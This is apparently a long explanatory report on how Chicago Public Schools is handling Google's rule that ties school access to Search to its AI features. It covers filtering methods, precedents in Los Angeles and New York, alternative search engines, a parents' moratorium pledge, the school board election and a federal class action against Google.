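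A simpler theory is that Google wants more people to use its AI. Jared Cooney Horvath, a neuroscientist and former teacher, told Rogelberg his guess was that the company was probably "doubling down" to push people toward AI. Rogelberg also cites an internal Google presentation from November 2020 about introducing students to the company's products. It included the line "You get that loyalty early, and potentially for life." A Google spokesperson responded that the documents mischaracterized the company's work.

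The presentation is good evidence that people at Google saw schools as a source of future customers. It is weaker evidence about the November rule, because it dates from two years before ChatGPT and concerns loyalty to Google in general. Wanting future customers could also be a reason against the rule, since students may get used to a competitor if their district leaves Search off and sends them there. Google would have to believe that few districts will do this. It has some reason to, since its Classroom platform has about 150 million users worldwide and Chromebooks made up more than half of the devices going to American classrooms by 2017.

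José Antonio Bowen, a former college president who advises on classroom technology, suggested to Rogelberg that integrating AI across products reduces Google's internal costs. Bowen offered no figures, but his explanation requires the fewest assumptions. Companies often prefer to maintain one version of a product, and Google has put AI at the center of this one. Unlike the antitrust theory, Bowen's explanation would also account for why Google gave administrators no switch for AI Mode before the court ruling and before the largest districts restricted AI.

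New York and Los Angeles both announced limits on student use of AI in September, two months before Google introduced its rule. Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, sees the rule as a response to those limits. At a committee meeting on November 13, she called it a "very cynical effort" to hold districts hostage and said the timing was "not coincidental," Merod reported.

Google partly agrees about the timing, attributing the new controls to feedback from educators "in recent months," which would include the August protests over Gemini and the September restrictions. That feedback explains why Google turned Gemini off by default, as critics wanted. It doesn't show that Google tied Search to AI as a punishment, because Search already included AI that schools couldn't turn off.

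Hank Thiele, an Illinois superintendent who has worked with Google for almost two decades, was more forgiving. He told NPR that the company had handled the message badly and should have admitted a mistake, but would probably listen to schools. Google had to clarify the rule on the day it was announced, which supports his criticism of the message. Better wording could have reassured districts that they didn't have to accept Gemini, but CPS would still have had no way to turn off the AI in Search.

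## How Chicago is trying to keep Google Search without AI

Chicago Public Schools (CPS) wanted students to have Google's search engine "without the AI component," a spokesperson said in a statement that The Chicago Focal published on November 12. The district had "not yet determined its response" to Google but was exploring ways to "independently suppress" Search's default AI mode. If it couldn't arrange this, it would "look to other search solutions."

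The word "arrangement" suggests that CPS still hoped for an agreement with Google, though "independently" suggests that it was also preparing to manage without one. TechSpot's *Chicago schools tell Google they'd rather lose Search* (2026) makes CPS sound more defiant than its statement justifies, because CPS named losing Google Search as a fallback it had not yet chosen.

It isn't clear which outlet published the statement first. The Chicago Focal quotes it at length, but the dispute had been in local news since at least November 9, when Eng wrote about the parents' protest.

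Rubin's *Google Says Schools Can’t Have Search Without AI* cites a November 18 New York Times report that New York City, Los Angeles and Chicago were considering other search engines. CPS did not answer Rubin's request for comment.

### The plan announced on December 3

On December 3, board member Karen Zaccor asked for an update at a meeting of the Student Success Committee. Ed Wagner, who heads the district's technology department, said his office would update its filters that night, test them over the next week and then apply them across the district, Kelleher reported. Wagner also said the district had begun talking to other search providers, but did not name them.

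On that schedule, the test would end around December 10. As of December 5 it had barely started, and CPS had published no results.

Kelleher's account mentions only AI summaries, so it's unclear whether the filters will also cover AI Mode. If CPS removes only the summaries, students will stop seeing AI answers they didn't ask for, but they could still use AI Mode to write an essay.

### How a filter removes AI from a results page

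A web filter can run on the school's network or in the browser on a student's device. This matters because Google encrypts its pages. Network equipment can normally detect that a student has connected to google.com, but not which page the student opened or what it contains.

AI Mode is the easier feature to block because its searches have a distinctive web address. When a student searches for the Great Chicago Fire, the address of the results page includes those words. If the student chooses AI Mode, Google adds the marker "udm=50" to the address, according to Fortinet, a maker of network security equipment. A filter can block any Google address that contains that marker.

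A network filter has to decrypt traffic before it can read the marker. In June 2026, Cisco published instructions for decrypting connections to Google and blocking only the addresses that AI Mode uses. Broadcom's *Edge SWG policy to block AI Mode search* describes a policy that sends the student to an ordinary search instead of an error page.

Decryption works only if the student's device trusts the filter, so the district installs a digital certificate on each device. The filter can then open the connection, inspect the page and encrypt it again before passing it on. This also lets the filter read everything a student types into Google, including searches about an illness or a pregnancy. Because the district blocks AI partly for privacy, it should consider how long it keeps records of these searches.

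A managed browser avoids this problem because it has access to the full address. Google's *Allow or block access to websites* explains how administrators can give Chrome a list of addresses to block. The list can apply to students who sign in with a school account on any device, or to browsers the district has enrolled.

Blocking an address doesn't work for AI Overviews, because the summary is on the same page as the links students need. The filter has to let the page load and hide only the summary. Browser extensions, small programs that add features to a browser, commonly do this. *DeSlop*, by Grivi, describes an extension that finds the section of the page containing the summary and hides it from the student, though Google still generates it. Google often sends the summary a moment after the rest of the page, so the extension keeps checking for it.

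Another approach sends every search to Google's "Web" view, which shows only links. The filter or browser does this by adding a different marker, "udm=14," to the address. DeSlop offers this as an option. The Web view omits the AI Overview, so the software doesn't have to find it on the page, but it also omits the information boxes that might give a student Chicago's population or the date of the Great Chicago Fire.

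| Method | What it removes | What it needs | What could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block AI Mode's addresses | AI Mode | A managed browser, or a network filter that decrypts Google traffic | Google changes the address or adds a new one |
| Hide the summary | AI Overviews | An extension or other software that can alter the page | Google changes the code around the summary |
| Send searches to the links-only view | AI Overviews and most other extras | A managed browser, or a network filter that can rewrite addresses | Google changes or drops the view, or puts AI in it |

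To keep Google Search without AI, CPS would need to block AI Mode and also either hide the AI summaries or send searches to the links-only view. Hiding the summaries leaves the AI Mode button in place, and the links-only view may leave it too. The links-only view seems the more reliable way to remove the summaries, because Google itself provides it.

Google often redesigns Search, and a redesign can break a filter even if Google doesn't intend it to. Niles Community Schools in Michigan, which gives away an extension called Hide AI Overview, warns users that Google changes the page frequently, Rubin reported. Jim Tyler, the district's technology director, included instructions for fixing the extension when a change breaks it.

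If Google renamed the section that holds the AI summary, students would start seeing AI answers again. The failure would be easy to miss because neither students nor the district would get an error message. A clumsy fix could also hide ordinary search results. A method that works on a Chromebook may fail on an iPad.

The week of testing can show whether the filters work on different devices, at school and at home, without interfering with Classroom or Docs, but not whether they will still work in March. To keep them working, CPS or a filtering company it hires would have to run a set of searches every few days and fix whatever had changed.

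Several companies and districts already have working tools for removing AI from Google Search. Months before Google announced its rule, Fairfax County, Virginia, developed a browser plug-in that hides the AI summaries. Securly, which sells web filters to schools, announced in early November that its product blocks both AI Mode and AI Overviews. Its chief executive, Tammy Wincup, told Rubin that the company had worked on AI filters for about two years. CPS has not said which product or method it is using.

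### What Los Angeles did

The Los Angeles school district is the best precedent for Chicago because it is even larger, with about half a million students. Its chief information officer, Jack Kelanic, told a school board committee in November that the district had turned off AI Mode on student devices at the beginning of the school year. Employees kept their access. *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026) reports that when the district announced its moratorium in early September, officials said software was blocking all generative AI tools on students' laptops and tablets.

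AI Overviews remained for about two more months. Members of the parent group Schools Beyond Screens spoke at the committee's meeting on Friday, November 13. By Monday, the summaries had disappeared from Google results on district devices, according to the Associated Press article *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026).

The district suspended Google's AI Overview without announcing it. The group asked parents for videos of their children's screens, which showed ordinary Google results without the overview. The district then confirmed the suspension, saying it was temporary and meant to keep students' experiences "age-appropriate and safe."

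Los Angeles hasn't explained how it did this. Ortutay and colleagues thought it had probably used another company's software, since the district's statement mentioned "third-party tools," and Merod also reported that it used a third-party app. Hunt (2026), in *Lausd blocks Google AI overview on student computers*, adds that Google played no part and that the suspension covers "most" students. These details need better confirmation, because Hunt's short article seems to draw on other outlets' reporting and dates the change two weeks later than the Associated Press does.

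The Los Angeles case shows that a very large district can remove AI Overviews quickly and keep the links. The change may have taken only a weekend, although staff could have been preparing for much longer. The evidence that it worked comes from parents' videos and the district's own statements. Nobody has published how often a summary still gets through or whether the filter also removes useful results, and a few weeks is too short to learn how well it works when Google redesigns Search.

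### Whether a filter can survive Google's rule

A filter can remove AI only from a results page that loads. Once Google turns Search off by default in early 2027, CPS would have to turn Search back on in the Admin console, along with its AI features, and then filter those features out again.

It is uncertain whether Google would accept this. Rubin describes the policy as applying to schools that "block its AI features," which could include a district that uses a filter. NPR's report that schools will lose Search if they don't want AI Overviews to appear sounds just as broad. But the only mechanism Google has described is the switch in the console. A district that turns Search on there would have met that condition, even if its own software then blocked the AI features.

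Google doesn't seem to have published any rule on whether schools may hide AI answers, but in practice it has tolerated a good deal of filtering. Its help pages explain how administrators can block web addresses, and Niles's instructions use Google's Admin console to install the extension across a district. Software contracts often forbid customers to interfere with a service, and Google might argue that hiding AI answers breaks such a term. Enforcing it against schools that hide a summary from 11-year-olds would be very bad publicity, so Google seems unlikely to ban filters.

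Google could also make filtering harder without forbidding it, either by dropping the links-only view or by mixing AI-written text with the links so thoroughly that filters would have no separate section to hide. It might do either for commercial reasons unrelated to schools.

The version of Search that Google is building for students is a more immediate risk. Its Guided Learning feature might appear in a different part of the page or at a new address, so CPS may need to rewrite the filters it tests in December 2026 soon after the rule takes effect. CPS could ask Google for early access through the pilot and test the filters on the new pages before the whole district depends on them.

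Alternatively, Google could let schools turn off AI features and keep Search. Hundreds of its employees signed a petition in November asking for this, Ortutay and colleagues reported. According to the petition, press reports of the decision made Google look as if it were punishing schools. Chicago's filters will have been a useful stopgap if Google agrees, but otherwise the district will have to maintain them for as long as it uses Search.

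### Other search engines

CPS manages Chrome on its students' accounts, so its technology staff could switch search engines fairly easily. "We can change the default search engine literally overnight," Kelanic said of Los Angeles. Teachers would need longer to update lessons that tell students to use Google.

But switching to another search engine would not necessarily remove AI. Ross advises districts to check each alternative's AI features, privacy practices and compatibility with school systems. CPS has not named a possible replacement. The table compares three familiar search engines as of early 2026, and the district would need to check the current versions.

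| | DuckDuckGo | Microsoft Bing | Kiddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI features | AI-written answers and a chatbot, both optional, plus a separate address for searching without AI | AI-written answers and links to Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot | Mainly links and pictures, with no general chatbot |
| Child safety | A strict filter for explicit results that a school can enforce | A strict filter for explicit results that a school can enforce | Designed for children, with editors choosing some results |
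| Student data | Says it doesn't keep a history of each person's searches | Collects search data, and can link it to an account if the student signs in | Says it doesn't collect information that identifies a user |
| Cost | Free, with ads | Free, with ads | Free, with ads |

DuckDuckGo comes closest to what CPS asked for in November. The district could send students to DuckDuckGo's AI-free address and wouldn't have to keep up with changes to Google's page. It would still need to make sure the explicit-content filter worked there. DuckDuckGo gets many of its links from Bing, so teachers should compare the results on real assignments before the district switches.

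Bing would fit more easily with the Microsoft products CPS staff already use, but it has much the same problem as Google, and CPS could end up writing filters for Bing's AI answers instead. Kiddle might suit a third-grader looking for facts about penguins, but it is too limited for a high school research paper. It also relies on Google's technology for much of its searching, so it wouldn't make the district fully independent of Google.

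An explicit-content filter is also only one part of child safety. Common Sense Media tested how Google's AI responds to a child in crisis, but didn't test these competitors. Removing the AI avoids the failures the group found, but a student in crisis would still need a search engine that puts a crisis hotline above the links. CPS can easily test this by typing in a few dozen worrying searches.

Privacy may be harder to settle. The Illinois student privacy law probably wouldn't cover these general search engines, so unless CPS negotiated an agreement, families would have to rely on each company's public promises. If CPS required its usual slow approval for educational software, the review might not finish before Google's change in early 2027. Students can search without an account, which limits what the company learns about them and might justify a quicker review.

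Any of these would cost almost nothing directly. The main drawbacks would be the staff time required and, possibly, worse search results. The district could reduce the risk by trying a different search engine in a few schools while it tests its Google filters, so that it would have a replacement ready if the filters failed mid-semester.

### What leaving Google altogether would involve

Some districts are considering dropping Google's products entirely if the company doesn't offer a permanent way to avoid the AI, according to Ortutay and colleagues. CPS has not said it is one of them, and Google's rule wouldn't require it to drop the products.

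The cost would depend on whether CPS also gave up its Chromebooks. These can run Microsoft Word and other Microsoft programs in a browser, and Microsoft offers schools a basic version free. CPS could replace Google's software and keep the laptops, at least until they wore out. Replacing one laptop for each of its 304,687 students, at $300 to $500 apiece, would cost roughly $90 million to $150 million for the hardware alone. That is a rough upper estimate, since charter schools may buy their own devices, but the expense would be very hard to justify while the district is short of money.

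Even the cheaper version would take a lot of work. Staff would have to move years of teachers' lessons, links and shared folders out of Google's package, rebuild classes in a new system and reconnect any other programs that students open with their Google login. The district employs more than 21,000 teachers, so two days of training for each would take over 42,000 working days.

A careful move from Google to Microsoft would probably take at least a full school year, with some schools going first, and CPS would have to run both systems in the meantime. The move might not keep AI out either, since Microsoft is adding Copilot to its own products and could someday tie AI to something schools need. Filtering out the AI in Search or switching to another search engine would be far cheaper, and CPS can try both while students keep using Docs and Classroom.

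## Parents, the elected school board and the lawsuit against Google

Staff at Chicago Public Schools (CPS) can run filters and change search engines without a board vote. They wrote the block on student chatbots and can lift it just as easily. Only the Chicago Board of Education can make the block a rule that the district's chief executive has to follow. CPS would not need the filters if Google let schools turn off the AI in Search. A group of parents is asking a federal court to order Google to do at least that.

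### What the parents' pledge would change

In the summer of 2026, Illinois Families for Public Schools (IFPS) asked every school board candidate to sign a "Pledge to Protect Human-Centered Education." Signers promise that the board will take four actions.

| The pledge | CPS in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A three-year moratorium on generative AI, with a new policy and public input before any use resumes | Students have no chatbots, under staff guidance with no end date. Employees can use Gemini, Gemini Notebook and Copilot. |
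| A chief privacy officer who reports to the chief executive, enforces student privacy law and answers to families | CPS has no such post, and several departments share the work. |
| Limits on screen time in all grades, and no device for each child before third grade | The AI block doesn't limit time on devices. |
| No face scans, fingerprints or voiceprints, except where a student's disability plan requires them | Elementary schools use Amira, a reading program that records children's speech. |

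Koumpilova (2026) reported in *Should Chicago's school board ban AI for three years?* that the moratorium would cover educators as well as students. This is the biggest difference from the present block. Teachers could no longer use Gemini to translate instructions into Spanish or put it on the screen for a class to question. CPS would have to stop its trials of AI tools for teachers. On a strict reading, it would also have to filter teachers' search results, because Google's new rule applies to student accounts and teachers will still see AI Overviews.

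Koumpilova describes the pledge's screen-time clause as eliminating school screen time before third grade, but the clause bans only "1:1" devices, meaning one for each child. A first-grade class could still watch a video together, and a few children could presumably share a computer.

Amira would be a hard case under two of the clauses. IFPS executive director Cassie Creswell objects to kindergartners using an AI tutor that records their speech. CPS told Axios that Amira is "evidence-based" and only a supplement to teaching. The ban on biometric collection might not apply to software that only checks a child's reading, because a recording isn't necessarily a voiceprint, which is a set of measurements used to identify a speaker. But Koumpilova reads the clause as covering voice recordings made by literacy software. The state student privacy law regulates such recordings but doesn't ban them,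 so the board would have to decide how strictly to limit them.

Creswell told Koumpilova that AI's risks are "absolutely outweighing the benefits right now" and that children can learn everything they need with little technology. Research somewhat supports the claim about risks when students use chatbots alone, but supports it much less when a teacher plans the lesson. The pledge relies on the Brookings Institution report that one reviewer criticized for not weighing the evidence systematically.

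The case for a three-year moratorium is also much weaker for older students than for second-graders. A moratorium adopted in early 2027 would last until early 2030, a few months before today's ninth-graders graduate. They would spend nearly all of high school without supervised practice using AI, though many would use it at home.

State officials haven't asked for a moratorium. In July 2026 the Illinois State Board of Education published a 400-page guide to AI that stresses human relationships in teaching and lets local decision-makers choose what to use AI for. The guide therefore gives the Chicago board little reason to adopt or reject the pledge.

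### The protest at Google's office

On Wednesday, November 11, students, teachers and parents gathered across the street from Google's office on North Morgan Street in Chicago. They were protesting the company's new rule on Search, according to Education Week's *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026). In effect, they demanded that schools be able to keep Search without taking AI.

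Education Week describes the rule as requiring schools to enable both AI Overviews and Gemini. Google had already said that schools could refuse Gemini and keep Search, so the complaint's objection to Gemini was out of date, but its objection to AI Overviews and AI Mode still applied.

By the time of the protest, parents and the district also agreed on one request to Google. In August, IFPS had been writing letters against a Gemini plan that CPS denied having, but by the week of the protest CPS was also saying that it wanted Google Search without the AI. The parents still wanted much more from CPS than the district was offering.

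### How many signers won seats

By early September, 24 of the 46 candidates had signed the pledge. The group's scorecard listed one write-in candidate as refusing and the other 21 as not having responded. The scorecard understates the opposition, because it lists Victor Henderson, an attorney running for board president, as not having responded when he had told Axios that he would not sign.

Henderson worried that the pledge would limit students' knowledge of the technology. He wanted CPS to move "carefully, transparently, and responsibly" and to protect children while preparing them for the world they are entering. Other critics, including some candidates and district officials, told Koumpilova that the pledge would deny educators useful tools. Chalkbeat's *i pledge disallegiance to ai* reports that some of those who didn't sign were cautious about AI but found the pledge too sweeping. A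 candidate could reasonably support the present block on student chatbots and still oppose taking Gemini away from teachers.

At least seven signers won in November. *Chicago School Board Election Results* (Kelleher, 2026) lists Jessica Biggs as president, Claudia Peralta in District 1B, Ebony DeBerry in 2A, Debby Pope in 2B, Norma Rios-Sierra in 3A and Karen Zaccor in 4A. Che "Rhymefest" Smith, who won again in 10A, had also signed. An eighth signer, Jason Dónes, led in 3B by 0.3 percentage points in the early hours after the election. Three winners had not responded to IFPS by late August: Margie Luczak in 1A, Ellen Rosenfeld in 4B and LaPamela Williams in 5A.

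A majority of the 21-member board is 11 votes, so these seven would need at least four more. The results are weak evidence of what voters thought of the pledge. Luczak and Williams each beat a candidate who had signed it, and all three candidates in 4A had signed it, so voters there couldn't use it to choose between them.

The outgoing board may be friendlier to a moratorium. Thirteen of its 21 members had signed by September 4, according to Illinois Families for Public Schools' *NY & LA limit screentime, genAI in schools*. The group pointed out that these members didn't need to wait until January to act, and Creswell asked the board in August to consider restrictions that fall. By early December the board had not adopted a moratorium. Some of the 13 may have meant to support one after a public process, and the board also faced layoffs and a large budget deficit. But the signatures have not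 yet led to a vote, and IFPS can't assume that the new board's signers will act faster.

### Jessica Biggs and the teachers union

Biggs signed the pledge on August 7. The scorecard shows the same sentence beside every signer's name, and she does not seem to have explained her views on AI publicly since signing. It therefore isn't clear whether she would apply the moratorium to teachers or to Amira, or how soon she would seek a vote.

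Koumpilova (2026) reported in *Chicago Elects Jessica Biggs, Current School Board Member and Former Principal* that Biggs had 48% of the vote the morning after the election, against 30% for Hilario Dominguez, an organizer for the Chicago Teachers Union, and 17% for Henderson. Biggs and Dominguez had both signed the pledge, and about three-quarters of voters chose one of them. This doesn't show that voters supported a moratorium, because the candidates also differed on the union's influence over the district.

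Most of the candidates the union backed had signed by mid-August, Axios reported. The union doesn't appear to have taken a public position on the three-year moratorium. Its endorsements are weak evidence that it supports the moratorium, because it had many other reasons to back those candidates. A ban on educators' use would also apply to the union's members, some of whom presumably use Gemini to plan lessons.

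The election reduced the union's influence. Most of the presumed winners had support from groups that favor school choice and oppose the union's power, according to Chalkbeat's *Chicago just voted for its first elected school board* (2026). Union-backed candidates were more likely to sign the pledge, so the result probably makes a moratorium harder to pass. But Biggs and Smith signed it without being affiliated with the union, so members who disagree about charter schools could still agree on a moratorium.

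### The policy the district is writing

CPS is preparing its own AI policy with the Council of the Great City Schools, whose members include the New York and Los Angeles districts. If the policy included the block, staff could no longer lift it on their own.

The policy might not include it, though. CPS has said it may turn on Gemini at individual high schools when they are ready, and staff could write this approach into the draft. If the board adopted that draft, it would make gradual student access the official rule, the opposite of what IFPS wants.

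Under the pledge, CPS would stop using generative AI before writing a policy with the public's help, but the district is writing the policy while its employees continue to use AI. Board members who signed the pledge could try to add a moratorium to the staff's draft, or vote for a short ban until the policy is finished. Either would require public input first, when parents and teachers could argue about exceptions.

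The pledge allows biometric collection when a student's disability plan requires it, but the version on the scorecard has no matching exception for generative AI. A student with dyslexia might depend on software that rewrites difficult text or reads it aloud. Federal disability law would probably protect a tool written into that student's plan, but a clear exception would save the family from arguing the point with the school.

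### New York and Los Angeles

The two largest American school districts announced their own restrictions in the first days of September 2026. IFPS cited them when it asked why Chicago had not done the same, though Chicago's block is in some ways broader.

| | Chicago | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades covered | All | Through eighth grade | Preschool through 12th grade |
| Duration | No end date | One year | One year |
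| Exceptions | Teacher demonstrations, Amira, and possibly Gemini at some high schools later | High school pilots, and some products already common in lower grades | Employees keep access to AI |
| Who announced it | Central office staff, in guidance for teachers | The school system's leadership | District officials |

Under the districts' official rules, a 16-year-old in Chicago has less access to AI at school than one in New York, where high schools can run pilots. Los Angeles is a closer comparison because its restrictions, like Chicago's, cover every grade. But Los Angeles announced a fixed length for its ban, so families know when officials will have to extend it, change it or let it expire. CPS could change its rule at any quarterly review or leave it in place for years without a public decision.

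The exceptions weaken New York's rule much as Amira weakens Chicago's. A coalition of New York parents had asked for a two-year moratorium. Illinois Families for Public Schools reported that the coalition welcomed the restrictions but was uneasy about how many products the city had exempted.

The Chicago pledge is stricter than the rules in New York and Los Angeles. It would last three times as long, and it covers teachers, who can still use AI in Los Angeles. Its screen-time clause is more ordinary, since New York also bans individual devices before third grade and Los Angeles bans them before second grade.

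### The lawsuit in Texas

On December 1, 2026, parents sued Google in federal court in Marshall, Texas. They seek to represent students and parents across the country in a class action. The other defendants are Google's parent company, Alphabet, and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, according to *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), a press release from Tech Justice Law, one of the four legal organizations behind the case.

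At least one plaintiff appears to be from Illinois. In *Parents in Eight States Sue Google to Remove Gemini From School Products*, an article on a small technology site, Faisal (2026) reports that eight parents are suing for themselves and for 11 children in Texas, California, Georgia, New York, Pennsylvania, Oklahoma, Illinois and Indiana. The article doesn't connect the Illinois family to Chicago. CPS is not a party to the case.

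The parents allege that Google knowingly sold schools defective AI products and used its dominance in education to make schools accept them. Their 146-page complaint contains ten legal claims, Faisal reported. Several are ordinary product liability claims that Google designed Gemini badly, failed to warn families and was negligent. Others concern invasion of privacy, a California law on companion chatbots and, for the Texas students only, a state law against deceptive business practices.

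The most unusual claim relies on Section 1983, a federal civil rights law that lets people sue those who violate their constitutional rights while acting with government authority. The parents argue that Google violated their right to due process, which courts have long held includes some control over a child's upbringing. This may be hard to prove against a private company, because the parents will have to show that Google acted with the authority of public schools while also arguing that it coerced those schools.

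The product claims look more conventional, but the families will need evidence that Google's AI harmed their children or is likely to. In product tests, researchers found that the AI in Search completed homework assignments and often failed to refer a child in crisis to help. These findings help the families but don't show what happened to these 11 children. A separate case may provide more direct evidence. Claims Journal's *Google Sued by Parents Trying to Keep AI Out of Schools* (2026) reports that a North Carolina family sued Google earlier in 2026, alleging that their daughter had spent months discussing suicidal thoughts with its AI on her Chromebook.

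The parents are not asking for money. They want the court to order Google to "eliminate" Gemini from its education products, as ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026) reported. By the complaint's count, about 35 million American children use those products for school. If the court won't go that far, the parents propose 11 narrower orders, which according to Faisal include:

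- turning Gemini off by default on school accounts and requiring a parent's verified consent to turn it on
- giving schools an off switch for the AI features in Search
- forbidding Google to make Search depend on accepting AI

Google has already promised part of the first item, because its November rule turns Gemini off unless a school chooses it. The item would add a parent's consent. One mother in the case told Bloomberg, whose story Claims Journal reprinted, that she had bought her son a Chromebook for homework and now worried that monitoring his every keystroke would damage their relationship. A school-controlled switch might not help her, since the school could turn the AI on.

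Google said it would review the claims and that it gives schools "control over the technology in their classrooms," including ways to manage access and set digital curfews. That response is fair for the Gemini chatbot but poor for the AI in Search.

### What a win would change in Chicago

The narrower orders would suit CPS better than the parents' main demand. An off switch for AI in Search is almost exactly what the district asked for in November. With that switch, CPS could enable Search without its AI and stop maintaining filters.

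A court order to remove Gemini from all of Google's education products would also remove the AI from students' searches. Teachers might lose Gemini too, since it is the district's approved chatbot for employees, unless the court made an exception for adults. CPS would also have to drop the idea of offering Gemini at selected high schools. IFPS, which wants a moratorium for teachers as well, would see these effects as advantages.

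Whatever the outcome of the lawsuit against Google, the district would need to keep blocking ChatGPT and Claude, which students could otherwise reach on the web. A court order against Google also wouldn't require the Chicago board to adopt a policy on AI.

The case probably won't help in time for Google's change in early 2027. Google can ask the judge to dismiss it, and the parents must persuade the court to let them represent a national class. Such cases often take years. A temporary order could come sooner, but the parents would have to convince the judge that they are likely to win and that their children would suffer serious harm in the meantime. CPS therefore has good reason to finish its filters, whatever it thinks of the lawsuit.

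### Calls for a federal investigation

On the day the parents sued, dozens of lawmakers asked the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Google's use of AI in schools. They included Democratic Representatives Greg Casar of Texas, Becca Balint of Vermont and Pramila Jayapal of Washington.

The lawmakers wrote that Google appears to be using its dominance in search to get ahead of other companies that sell AI tutoring to schools. This argument is about competition and doesn't depend on whether the AI harms children. It fits the rule on Search fairly well, because a school that wants the leading search engine must also take Google's AI. It fits less well with the lawmakers' accusation that Google is forcing Guided Learning into Google Classroom, because the company released that version only to schools that had already enabled Gemini.

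Chris Mufarrige, who heads consumer protection at the FTC, told senators the same day that the agency was taking the issue "very, very seriously," but he wouldn't say whether it had opened an investigation. In 2019, Google's YouTube paid $170 million to the FTC and state regulators for illegally collecting personal information from children under 13. That case was about data, so it offers limited guidance on whether regulators would force Google to separate Search from AI.
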